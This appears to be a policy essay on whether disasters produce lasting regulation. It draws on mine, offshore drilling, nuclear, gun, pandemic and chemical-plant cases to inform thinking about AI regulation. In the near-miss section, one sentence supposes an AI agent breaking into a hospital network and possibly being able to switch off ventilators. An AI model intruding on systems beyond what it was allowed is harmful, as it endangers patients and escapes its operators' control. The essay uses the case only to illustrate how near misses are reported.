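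One disaster can also draw attention away from another. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded 15 days after the Upper Big Branch mine. Davitt McAteer, a former head of the mine safety agency, led an independent investigation of the mine explosion. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Six questions for J. Davitt McAteer*, he attributed the lack of new rules to unfinished investigations and to the oil spill, which had replaced the mine on the legislative agenda. Kingdon's suggestion that two disasters close together can look like a trend may therefore hold only when people see them as examples of the same problem.

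### One bad company

People blamed the Upper Big Branch explosion mainly on Massey Energy, the company that owned the mine. Federal and independent investigators found that Massey had let explosive coal dust build up. It had also kept two sets of safety records, and the set it showed inspectors left out hazards. Massey blamed an unforeseeable surge of gas, but few people outside the company seem to have believed this.

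Although the accident had a clear culprit, opponents of a new law could condemn Massey and still say that the existing rules were good enough. In The Hill's *Kline hammers Massey for ‘systemic failure’ to protect Upper Big Branch miners*, John Kline, the Republican chairman of the House committee responsible for mine safety, argues that even the strongest laws fail if companies don't obey them and officials don't enforce them. HuffPost's *New enforcement tools for MSHA, greater use of existing enforcement* describes similar testimony from a mining industry lobbyist, who wanted the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to use its existing powers before getting broad new ones.

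Supporters of a new law also blamed a few bad companies. Cecil Roberts, president of the miners' union, told the same Senate hearing that 95% of the industry did not have a problem like Massey's and that the other 5% "don't care what law you pass". According to Coal Age's *MSHA's Main insists expanded authority is needed*, the Democrat George Miller asked whether Congress would keep giving power to "rogue operators". Roberts and Miller concluded that the regulator needed stronger powers against the worst companies. Because both sides blamed those companies, blaming Massey could not settle whether a new law was needed.

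MSHA's own failures made it harder to argue for a new law. In the 16 months before the explosion, its inspectors ordered parts of the mine closed 64 times, but the agency never declared a "pattern of violations", which would have allowed much tougher action. A panel of outside experts concluded that timely enforcement might have prevented the explosion, which supported Kline's view that the existing law was adequate. But the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, says MSHA avoided the declaration partly because Massey would then have contested more citations and tied up the agency's staff. If so, the law itself made enforcement difficult. The law also gave MSHA no power to force companies to hand over documents for its accident investigations, and it treated a safety crime that killed miners as only a misdemeanour.

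The Democrats' 2010 bill would have addressed some of these problems by raising penalties, protecting whistleblowers and making dangerous mines easier to close. It reached the House floor in December, so late in the session that its supporters used a fast procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. Most members who voted supported the bill, but it failed because nearly 30 Democrats and all but one of the Republicans opposed it. It would probably have failed in the Senate anyway, where Republicans had threatened to block it.

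The 2006 law had passed within six months of Sago, with no objection in the Senate. The miners at Sago had died without access to life-saving equipment, and the law focused on the response to accidents, such as emergency supplies and rescue. Any mine could lack those things, so members of Congress could support the law without treating the industry as dishonest. Howard McKeon, a Republican who backed it, said it had "rare support from both labor and industry".

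McKeon also said in 2006 that Congress should not delay, although the federal report on Sago did not appear until the following year. In 2010 he voted against the new bill and told colleagues to wait for the investigation. In these two cases, whether he wanted to wait depended less on how much investigators knew than on what the bill would do. Waiting for the facts can still be sensible, since Congress might otherwise fix the wrong problem.

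Blame was only one of several differences between the two cases, and the cost to the industry probably mattered more. The 2010 bill threatened mining companies with closures and heavier penalties, and the industry spent more than $21 million on lobbying that year. HuffPost found that 25 of the 27 Democrats it counted as voting no had received money from the mining industry, compared with less than a third of all House Democrats. This doesn't show that donations changed votes, because companies may give to politicians who already agree with them, and two of the largest Democratic recipients voted for the bill. The political situation also differed, with Republicans controlling both Congress and the White House in 2006 and a Democratic president occupied with healthcare in 2010.

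### Repairs without a new law

Although Congress did not act, the Upper Big Branch disaster led to stricter mine safety rules. MSHA issued an emergency standard on coal dust and a rule requiring companies to check their mines for violations. In January 2013 it adopted another rule to crack down on repeat offenders (Society of Environmental Journalists, *MSHA OKs Mine Safety Rules*, 2013). It also began surprise inspections of mines with bad records and used its "pattern of violations" powers for the first time.

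Mining companies can change their behaviour after a disaster too. Gowrisankaran, Lutz and Burgess (2015) studied US underground coal mines and found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. They estimated that the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the added safety, using standard values for lives and injuries. Someone who accepts those values could argue that mines overreact to disasters even without a new law.

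Relying on enforcement is risky because it can weaken again without a change in the law. Joseph Main, who led MSHA at the time, told Insurance Journal (2012) that past disasters had happened when enforcement was slacking off. *Mine safety reform stalled three years after deadly blast* (KTOO, 2013) reported that lawyers hired to clear thousands of disputed safety citations were facing layoffs. Some members of Congress blamed budget cuts, while the Labor Department said it had always planned to phase the work out. Either way, the agency was about to lose staff who helped uphold its penalties.

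The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how much a regulator can change on its own authority, and how easily a later government can revise those changes. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The spill was more than ten times as large as the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which had led to a major law. The House passed a bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, but the Senate never did. A 2012 law sent most of the civil penalties for the spill to restoration and economic recovery around the Gulf, but it did not make drilling safer.

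The Interior Department already had broad legal powers over offshore drilling, so it could act without Congress. Its Minerals Management Service had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, and critics thought the first job weakened the second. The department renamed the agency within two months and later divided its work among three bodies, one of which, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, now handles only safety and environmental protection. The department also issued an emergency rule on the design of wells and on blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

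The fuller regulation, known as the well control rule, came in April 2016, six years after the explosion. It set higher standards for blowout preventers, required independent checks of the equipment and made companies monitor risky wells from shore in real time. In 2019 the Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule, including the requirements for monitoring and independent checks. The bureau said it had left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. The Biden administration tightened some requirements again in 2023.

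The Interior Department's existing powers may have made a new law less likely. Unlike the FDA after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, the department could set stricter rules without one, so members of Congress could leave the work to it and avoid a fight with the oil industry. Stricter rules came sooner than if the country had waited for the Senate, but a new administration could rewrite them without a vote in Congress.

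Regulators can also be slow. In December 2008 the wall of a waste pond in Kingston, Tennessee, gave way and released about 1.1 billion gallons of coal-ash slurry. A bill to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate coal ash did not pass. The EPA prepared a proposal to treat the ash as hazardous waste, but the White House office that reviews regulations made it add a milder option that industry preferred. The EPA chose the milder option in its final rule, which it announced six years after the spill.

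### An industry that inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

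The Kemeny commission reported in October that the main problems lay with people and organisations, including poor training, confusing procedures and a regulator that paid too much attention to equipment. It recommended replacing the five members who ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator, and called on the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Carter kept the five members but gave their chairman more power.

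The industry had already decided to create such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and opened it before the end of 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant and keeps their findings confidential. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' motive. Another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

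INPO may have reduced the pressure for a new law. Politicians who don't want to regulate an industry can point to the industry's own safety programme, as they now can with the 2026 White House accord on AI. But there is little direct evidence that INPO prevented a law from passing. Congress was already divided over nuclear power, and Carter had rejected the boldest proposal for reasons that had little to do with INPO.

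INPO probably made plants safer. Managers had to explain poor results to the heads of other companies, and the industry's insurer used INPO's ratings when it set premiums. The average US reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but about one or fewer a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the regulator, the NRC, was also tightening its rules. Rees thought INPO worked partly because companies knew the NRC could step in if they ignored it. Voluntary schemes without a strong regulator behind them may work less well.

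Three Mile Island led to little new legislation, but the NRC tightened its regulation a good deal. It stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, ordered changes to training, control rooms and equipment, and in 1980 required plants to have approved emergency plans covering the surrounding area. Congress did not rewrite nuclear safety law, but it used the NRC's funding bill that year to raise the maximum fine and support emergency planning. INPO's inspections supplemented these rules.

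### Disasters that almost happened

Eighteen months before a stuck valve helped cause the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators at both plants made similar mistakes with the cooling water, but Davis-Besse was running at only about a tenth of full power and its operators closed off the leak in time. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send plant operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

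Davis-Besse was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or safeguards. Experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin suggest that near misses often make people more willing to take the risk again, even though they are a chance to learn about a danger without anyone getting hurt.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, escaped failure only by luck in another, and failed in a third. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather. They were more likely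 to drive on if they knew the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed.

Participants in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) imagined living in a house at risk from a natural hazard. Those who learned that the house had escaped damage in earlier storms by chance were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, participants considered whether to evacuate given different stated probabilities of hurricane damage, and the near-miss effect remained strong.

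Feeling safer after a lucky escape is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a family thinks its house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10% chance of damage in each storm, or fragile, with a 40% chance. The average risk is 25%. If the house survives three storms undamaged, the chance that it is sturdy rises to about 77%, and the family should lower its estimate for the next storm to about 17%. If the family instead took the three storms as proof that the house was sturdy, it would underestimate the risk at 10%. And when people already know the probability of damage, as in the experiments, they have no reason to revise it after a lucky escape.

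Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they are described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin compared near misses that looked like disasters that did not happen with those that looked like disasters that almost happened. In one hurricane scenario, the participant's home had come through earlier storms undamaged, but some participants also learned that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. Learning only that the home had escaped damage made people less willing to protect themselves, while the detail about the car countered that effect and encouraged precautions. The researchers found the same pattern in decisions about Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

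Airline records support the idea outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

Nobody in these studies was deciding whether to pass a law, and legislators have to consider voters and lobbyists as well as the danger. Still, officials often learn about a near miss from the organisation that had it, which has a reason to stress that no harm was done. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and changes nothing, the company that made the agent can truthfully report that no patients were hurt. A report that the agent could have switched off the ventilators would describe the same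 event, and officials would probably be more likely to act on it.

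## When does a disaster lead to looser rules?

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Three weeks later the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it voted to let teachers carry guns in schools. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, quote Chuck Brannan, a Republican legislator who argued that arming teachers "allows the good guys to stop the bad". The change counts as loosening whether or not it made schools safer, because it removed a restriction on carrying guns.

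We can't tell from one state whether such laws are a typical response to a shooting. The best evidence that a disaster can lead to looser rules comes from Luca and colleagues, who looked for a pattern across all 50 states over 25 years.

### Twenty-five years of gun laws

The researchers collected about 20,400 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed 169 public mass shootings in which the attacker killed at least three people other than relatives or romantic partners. These shootings killed 940 people, about 0.1% of all Americans who died from gunshots in that period.

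The researchers hired paralegals to classify the laws from summaries, with two people coding each one. A law counted as tightening or loosening only if both coders agreed. They agreed on 872 tightening laws and 312 loosening laws, and on several hundred more that were neutral, mixed or too vague to classify. They disagreed about nearly half of all the laws. But when both coders chose the same direction, they were right at least 90% of the time, judging by a set of bills the researchers had classified from the full text.

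Luca and colleagues compared changes in the number of gun bills between states that had a mass shooting and states that didn't, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose one state has a mass shooting and its gun bills rise from 10 to 13 the next year, while in a similar state with no shooting they rise from 10 to 11, perhaps because of a national debate. Bills grew by 30% in the first state and 10% in the second, so the estimated effect of the shooting is 1.3 divided by 1.1, or about 18% more bills. The study made this comparison for all the states and years at once, adjusting for factors such as unemployment and which party controlled the legislature.

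The method depends on the two groups of states being on similar paths beforehand. For example, earlier studies had found that mass shootings raised the local Democratic vote by six to nine percentage points. But the counties where shootings happened were already moving toward the Democrats, and the effect almost vanished when Hassell and Holbein (2024) accounted for that in *Despite past evidence new research shows gun violence has little impact*.

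The gun-law finding could have the same problem if the Republican states that had shootings were already loosening their laws faster than others. The evidence is fairly reassuring, since earlier gun laws did not predict where shootings would happen, and made-up shootings assigned to random years showed no effect. Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra also report, in conference slides also titled *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, that the results stayed the same when they allowed each state its own trend over time.

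### More bills, and looser laws in Republican states

In the year after a mass shooting, state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills. The average state had about 16 a year, so the increase was two or three bills.

The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. In Republican-controlled states, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled, while in Democratic-controlled states it did not change significantly. The number of laws that tightened restrictions did not change significantly under either party.

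The estimated increase in laws loosening gun rules grew from one version of the paper to the next. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2016), an early draft, put it at 75%. The 2019 working paper gives 115% in its text, although its main coefficients imply 123% to 135%. The version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020 gives 120%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. The estimated increase in bills after a shooting barely changed between the 2019 and 2020 versions, rising from 48% to 50% for Republican legislatures and staying at 11% for Democratic ones.

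These revisions are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The standard error in the 2019 paper implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 270% more loosening laws. Republican legislatures therefore fairly clearly passed more of these laws after shootings, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

The finding of no effect on tightening laws is also less certain than it sounds. For Democratic legislatures, the data are compatible with anything from about 24% fewer tightening laws to 33% more. The researchers also mention in a footnote that the number of tightening laws increased significantly, under both parties, after shootings that killed ten or more people. That result comes from only 11 cases and could easily be due to chance. Still, a very severe disaster might have a different effect from an ordinary one, and many people who expect an AI disaster to bring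 regulation have a very severe one in mind.

### What a doubling means

The doubling started from a low number. The average state passed 0.25 loosening laws a year, or one every four years. If Republican-controlled states normally pass them at that rate, doubling it in the year after a mass shooting would add about one law for every four shootings.

Most of these states would still pass no loosening law in the year after a shooting. If laws pass at random times, the chance that a state passes at least one such law rises from about 22% to 39%. The 15% increase in bills would mean about 245 extra bills across 100 average states.

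The study's estimates show how far each kind of law departed from its usual number after a mass shooting. The average state usually passed 0.70 tightening laws a year, nearly three times as many as loosening ones, so the estimates don't support UCLA Anderson Review's statement that laws adopted after a mass shooting were more likely to loosen gun regulation than to tighten it. A count also treats every law alike, so three laws that adjust penalties would weigh more than one that ends permits for carrying a gun.

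### Attention helps whoever is ready to use it

Luca told Quartz that after a mass shooting, politicians in both parties become "more opportunistic about pushing the things they would have wanted" before it (*Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*). The shooting draws attention to guns, and the party in power uses that attention to pass the laws it already wanted.

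The first part of this explanation has good support. The researchers estimate that each death in a mass shooting had about 125 times as much effect on the number of bills as an ordinary gun murder. This figure is rough, and the estimate was 80 in the 2016 draft. Each extra hour of evening news coverage was associated with 13% more bills, but the coverage may not be the cause, because deadlier shootings also get more coverage.

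There is also evidence that mass shootings don't change politicians' minds. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings*, used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators. Among 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district, positions did not measurably change on average, and the data rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. School shootings and shootings with many deaths made no detectable difference either.

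After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the area's Republican state senator, John McKinney, moved toward stricter gun laws. Chen and Kappelman found that legislators with no shooting in their district made equally large shifts about as often, although journalists treated McKinney's as a change of heart. One Californian Republican told them that party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost the party $1 million in defending the seat, but they could not confirm the story. Because their method compares legislators near a shooting with those further away, it would miss the effect of a shooting that moved legislators everywhere by the same amount.

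However, if the party in power simply passed what it already wanted, Democratic legislatures should have passed more laws tightening gun control after shootings, and this study detected no such increase. Luca and colleagues suggest that the two sides differed in how well organised they were. Gun-rights supporters were more likely to write letters and give money, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the membership of the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group. Gun ownership rates did not seem to explain the results. So legislators probably needed both power and organised supporters who would reward them for acting.

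Later events fit this account. Sandy Hook led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, which spent more than $15 million on state races in 2020 and helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia that required background checks for all gun sales. That year, states passed 42 laws that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In January 2023, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Mass shootings lead to widening divide on state gun policies* reported that Democratic-led states had responded to shootings in their own states with further limits on guns. Without a comparison group, these counts and examples can't show that the shootings caused the laws.

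### What the gun study leaves out

For the year after a shooting, the study compares the state where it took place with other states. If Sandy Hook led legislators in every state to pass stricter laws, this comparison would not show the effect. That may well have happened, since Everytown's *View the Data* reports a steep rise in gun safety laws after Sandy Hook and another after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. However, Everytown is a campaign group and was counting the laws it favours.

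The one-year limit can cause errors in the other direction. Poliquin, in a 2022 article, gives the example of a Texas law that let people carry handguns without a licence or training. The governor signed it two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso in 2019. The study's method would not have linked the law to the attack, but it is hard to know whether they should be linked, because Texas might have passed the law anyway.

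Republican legislatures also often do nothing. After a shooter killed six people at a Nashville school in 2023, Tennessee's legislature declined to debate new gun laws that year, as Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *After Nashville Shooting, Democratic States Push for New Gun Restrictions* (2023).

Guns may also be an unusual subject, because the two parties settled on opposite positions long ago and each has a theory of what causes shootings. Poliquin observes that Republicans tend to blame the individual attacker, while Democrats look for policy failures. Public opinion can also divide by party. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, found that mass shootings increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, though school shootings increased support for gun legislation in both parties.

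Each side also has organisations that respond quickly. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026) examined donations to US House candidates from political action committees (PACs), which raise money for campaigns. After a fatal school shooting, gun-rights PACs gave about 31% more in closely contested districts and gun-safety PACs about 20% more, according to Stanford University's *Study examines PAC contributions after school shootings* (2026). The researchers think the two sides often cancelled each other out. That would help explain why Congress rarely acts, while a state legislature firmly controlled by one party can.

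In a field where the parties have not yet taken fixed positions, a disaster might change more minds. It would also be harder to predict which remedy the party in power would choose.

### Public health powers after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a second test of the same explanation. In 2021 and 2022, many US states passed laws that limited what governors and health officials could do in an epidemic. But a pandemic is not much like a shooting. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue in *During Disaster* that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the usual sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected a pandemic. The pandemic also reached every state, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

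By the middle of 2021, at least eight states had passed laws limiting public health officials' authority, according to Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials' Authority* (2021). That September, KFF Health News reported in *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* that at least 26 states had permanently weakened public health powers. At least 16 states had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and at least 17 had banned COVID vaccine mandates or proof of vaccination, or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid.

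*State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (Network for Public Health Law, 2022) counts 185 such laws between January 2021 and May 2022, out of more than 1,500 bills. Of these, 61 restricted emergency orders and 60 concerned vaccines. *Nearly half of all states have now passed laws limiting authority* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022) gives a narrower count of 21 states that had restricted emergency orders by July 2022.

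Supporters argued that the laws restored a balance between governors and legislatures. Emergency powers designed for a few weeks had lasted more than a year, often held by unelected officials. Kentucky's law, for example, ends many emergency restrictions after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Trent Garner, a Republican state senator who co-sponsored a ban on mask mandates in Arkansas, wanted to take power from "so-called experts" and let families decide.

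Critics replied that legislatures are slow and that many of the laws would also apply to future outbreaks of other diseases. Montana health officials worried about measles and whooping cough after the state curbed their power to order quarantines. An older Oregon law suggests the worry is reasonable. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon banned employers from requiring health workers to take an HIV vaccine if one was ever invented. In 2021 the same law kept employers from imposing their own COVID-19 vaccine requirements on health workers, although the state could still require vaccination and announced a mandate that August. Wayne Fawbush, the Democrat who sponsored the 1989 law, told KFF Health News that he would not have pushed it through had he known.

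One criticism of Tennessee's limit on mask mandates goes too far. The state allowed mandates only in a declared emergency with at least 1,000 new infections per 100,000 residents over 14 days. The Network for Public Health Law calls this nearly impossible to meet, noting that the weekly rate stayed below 1,000 in two of the state's three worst waves. But 1,000 infections over 14 days averages 500 a week, so those waves might have met the threshold.

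The COVID laws fit the explanation from the gun study in several ways. Republican legislators led the effort, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, had already promoted a model bill on emergency powers that seems to have inspired dozens of state bills. Opponents were poorly organised. Health departments were busy with the vaccination campaign, and North Dakota had no health director to argue against the bills because three had resigned in 2020.

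In other ways the pandemic fits the pattern less well. Legislators were reacting more to lockdowns and mask rules than to the disease, so they were not just passing a remedy they had wanted before the pandemic. The party in power was also divided. The legislatures of Indiana and North Dakota overrode vetoes by governors of their own party. Arkansas's Republican governor signed the ban on mask mandates and later asked legislators for an exception for schools, but did not get one. Part of the conflict was about which branch of government should decide, and party preferences don't explain that. The pandemic also shows that strict emergency measures can themselves create demand for looser rules, which the gun study could not show.

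### Three routes to looser rules

Rules can loosen after a disaster in three ways, which happen at different times and need different evidence.

Direct loosening happens while the disaster still has people's attention. Its supporters publicly defend it as the right response, as Brannan did when Florida let teachers carry guns. Most of the COVID laws are also examples, although they mainly stopped officials from imposing new duties rather than cancelling old ones. Some of these laws added restrictions, such as Montana's ban on employers requiring vaccination.

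In a trade, legislators loosen some rules in exchange for a narrow new one. A 2021 Alaska law gave businesses broad protection from lawsuits over COVID-19 and made it easier for certain workers who caught the disease to claim compensation. The coders agreed that 79 of the gun laws both tightened and loosened rules. An example in the study's appendix requires a licence to run a gun show but ends the waiting period for buyers who already have a permit to carry a concealed weapon.

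A law that tightens some rules and loosens others isn't necessarily the result of a bargain, since legislators may have put unrelated proposals in one bill. But industries sometimes seek such a trade. Oil and shipping companies wanted federal limits on liability to override stricter state laws, but they did not get that override even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Preemption in AI bills could be part of a similar trade. A trade loosens the rules overall if the new duty requires less than the ones it replaces.

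Some rules adopted after a disaster are loosened once public attention has faded. The Trump administration relaxed the rule on offshore wells nine years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and some rules on chemical plants have had a similar history. Industries still have a reason to oppose costly rules when the public has lost interest.

*The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern like this in corporate political donations. Firms cut back on visible donations when an issue became prominent and resumed once the public lost interest. This is only indirect evidence, because the paper covers donations, not repeals. But a company that keeps quiet after a disaster may not have accepted the new rules. A study like the one on guns, which stops counting after a year, would also miss later repeals.

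## Do rules adopted after chemical accidents last?

Chemical safety law is old enough to show whether rules last after public attention fades. Europe passed its first law on major chemical accidents in 1982 and later strengthened it. The United States passed two laws after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and both are still in force. Since 2017, however, federal officials have tightened, delayed, cut and restored their rules under one of those laws, and in 2026 they proposed cutting them again.

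### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic compound. Nobody died at the time, but about 200 people, many of them children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities evacuated more than 700 people and had tens of thousands of animals killed to keep the dioxin out of food. The company took more than a week to tell officials what the cloud contained.

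In 1982 the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive. Companies had to identify the dangers at their plants and take precautions. Those with large amounts of dangerous substances also had to report them to the authorities and plan for emergencies. Governments had to make sure people living nearby knew what to do in an accident. The directive had other causes besides the Seveso accident. An explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people in 1974, and Britain was already working on rules for such plants.

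The European Union replaced the directive with stricter versions in 1996 and 2012. It also widened the rules in 2003, two years after an ammonium nitrate explosion killed about 30 people in Toulouse. The directive has probably lasted partly because no single government can repeal it.

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different toxic chemical leaked from the Institute plant and sent more than 100 people to hospital. The second leak made it harder for Americans to dismiss Bhopal as a foreign problem.

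Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. AIHA's *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026), from an association of workplace health specialists, traces the Act to concerns about Bhopal. Companies must tell state and local officials and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they store, and the public can ask to see the reports. Many companies must also report how much toxic material they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The Act did not limit what a plant could store or require it to change its equipment.

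Congress went further in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, a year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. It told the EPA to require a risk management plan from every plant that holds more than a set amount of certain dangerous substances. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists what a plan must contain: an assessment of what could leak and whom it could reach, a history of past accidents, and programmes for preventing new ones and responding to them. Congress wanted the rule by November 1993, but the EPA didn't issue it until June 1996.

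The 1990 law also led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to issue a separate standard to protect workers. It created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The Board began work in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser business in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to fight the fire or help, and damaged more than 150 buildings.

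The business had filed a risk management plan for ammonia but not for ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list of regulated substances. It had reported its ammonium nitrate under the 1986 disclosure law, but officials had not used that information to make a plan, and the volunteer firefighters had no training for an ammonium nitrate explosion.

President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety in August 2013. The EPA published its amendments to the risk management rule on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office. Refineries, chemical manufacturers and paper mills would have to study whether they could use safer technology. After an accident, a company would have to look for the root causes and hire an outside auditor. Plants would also have to hold exercises with local emergency services and give the public more information.

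The EPA still did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded in West, to its list of regulated substances. The amendments would have given the business there some new duties because of its ammonia.

The Trump administration postponed the amendments until February 2019, but a federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018. In November 2019 the EPA signed a new rule that removed most of the accident prevention duties and some of the disclosure duties, and kept but reduced the requirements for emergency exercises. Most of the prevention duties had 2021 deadlines, so the EPA repealed them before companies had to comply. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) confirms that many of the 2017 provisions never took effect.

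New accidents did not stop the EPA from loosening the amendments. In August 2017, floodwater from Hurricane Harvey cut the power to the refrigeration at a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The chemicals caught fire, and the fumes made emergency workers ill. On 27 November 2019, a week after the EPA signed the looser rule, explosions at a plant in Port Neches, Texas, forced tens of thousands of people to leave their homes. The EPA published the looser rule three weeks later.

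In March 2024, the Biden administration restored many of the 2017 duties and added new ones. The new rule required some plants to adopt at least one safer measure where practicable, rather than only study the options. In December 2024, the EPA rejected a petition to reconsider the rule, but three months later, under President Trump, it announced that it would do so. In February 2026, it proposed to remove or weaken many of the 2024 provisions. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, expected a final rule by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

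The 2024 rule therefore remains law, although most of its deadlines are not until May 2027. Twice in nine years, the EPA has adopted a requirement to study safer technology, but no plant has yet reached a federal deadline for doing so.

### Was it an accident or a crime?

In May 2016, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had deliberately set the fire in West. The public comment period on the EPA's proposed amendments closed two days later. In 2017, industry groups petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule, partly because of the ATF's finding. They argued that the rule was meant to prevent accidents, but the disaster that prompted it had been a crime. They also warned that publishing more information about chemical plants could help future attackers. The EPA cited the ATF's finding as one reason for delaying the rule.

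The finding concerned how the fire started, not why it killed 15 people. The Chemical Safety Board had investigated the deaths and pointed to the wooden building and bins that held the ammonium nitrate, the lack of sprinklers, and the firefighters' poor knowledge of the danger. These would have mattered however the fire started. In 2018, the appeals court judges also thought arson was a weak reason to delay provisions meant to protect emergency responders, because most of the dead were responders. The EPA had also based its amendments on about 1,500 other accidents over ten years.

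Industry's security argument was stronger. A public description of the worst leak a plant could have may help someone who wants to cause one, and Congress had already restricted access to those descriptions in 1999. But this concern applied to the disclosure provisions and did little to justify removing the duty to study safer technology.

The finding was also less certain than it would have been with an arrest or a confession. ATF investigators reached it by testing possible accidental causes and ruling them out, and nobody had been charged by the tenth anniversary of the explosion. Even so, opponents of the rule could use an official finding to present the disaster as a crime rather than an accident, without having to show that fertiliser stores were safe.

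### Cost and duplication

Industry mainly complains that the EPA's rules cost too much and repeat what OSHA already requires. *EPA’s Proposal to Change the Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule* (2026), from the law firm Williams Mullen, calls some of the 2024 requirements "duplicative and onerous". The complaint about duplication has some basis, since the EPA describes the prevention programme for its most heavily regulated plants as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's standard, and Congress told the two agencies to coordinate their requirements.

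The EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. Duplication can explain only a small part of this, because about 85% of the savings come from cutting back the requirements on safer technology, and OSHA's standard has no equivalent requirements. The largest item, about $168 million a year, is what plants would have spent to put safer measures in place. If those measures would have prevented accidents, the public would suffer damage that offsets some of the savings. The proposal's summary of benefits does not include a dollar figure for that damage.

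The EPA also argues that no specific data show that the current standards have reduced accidents or would do so. Such data could hardly exist for the newest requirements, because companies have not yet had to comply with them. In 2019 the agency looked at New Jersey and Massachusetts, which had similar requirements, and found no clear reduction in accidents. This is weak evidence against the safer technology requirement, because serious accidents are rare and two states provide few of them.

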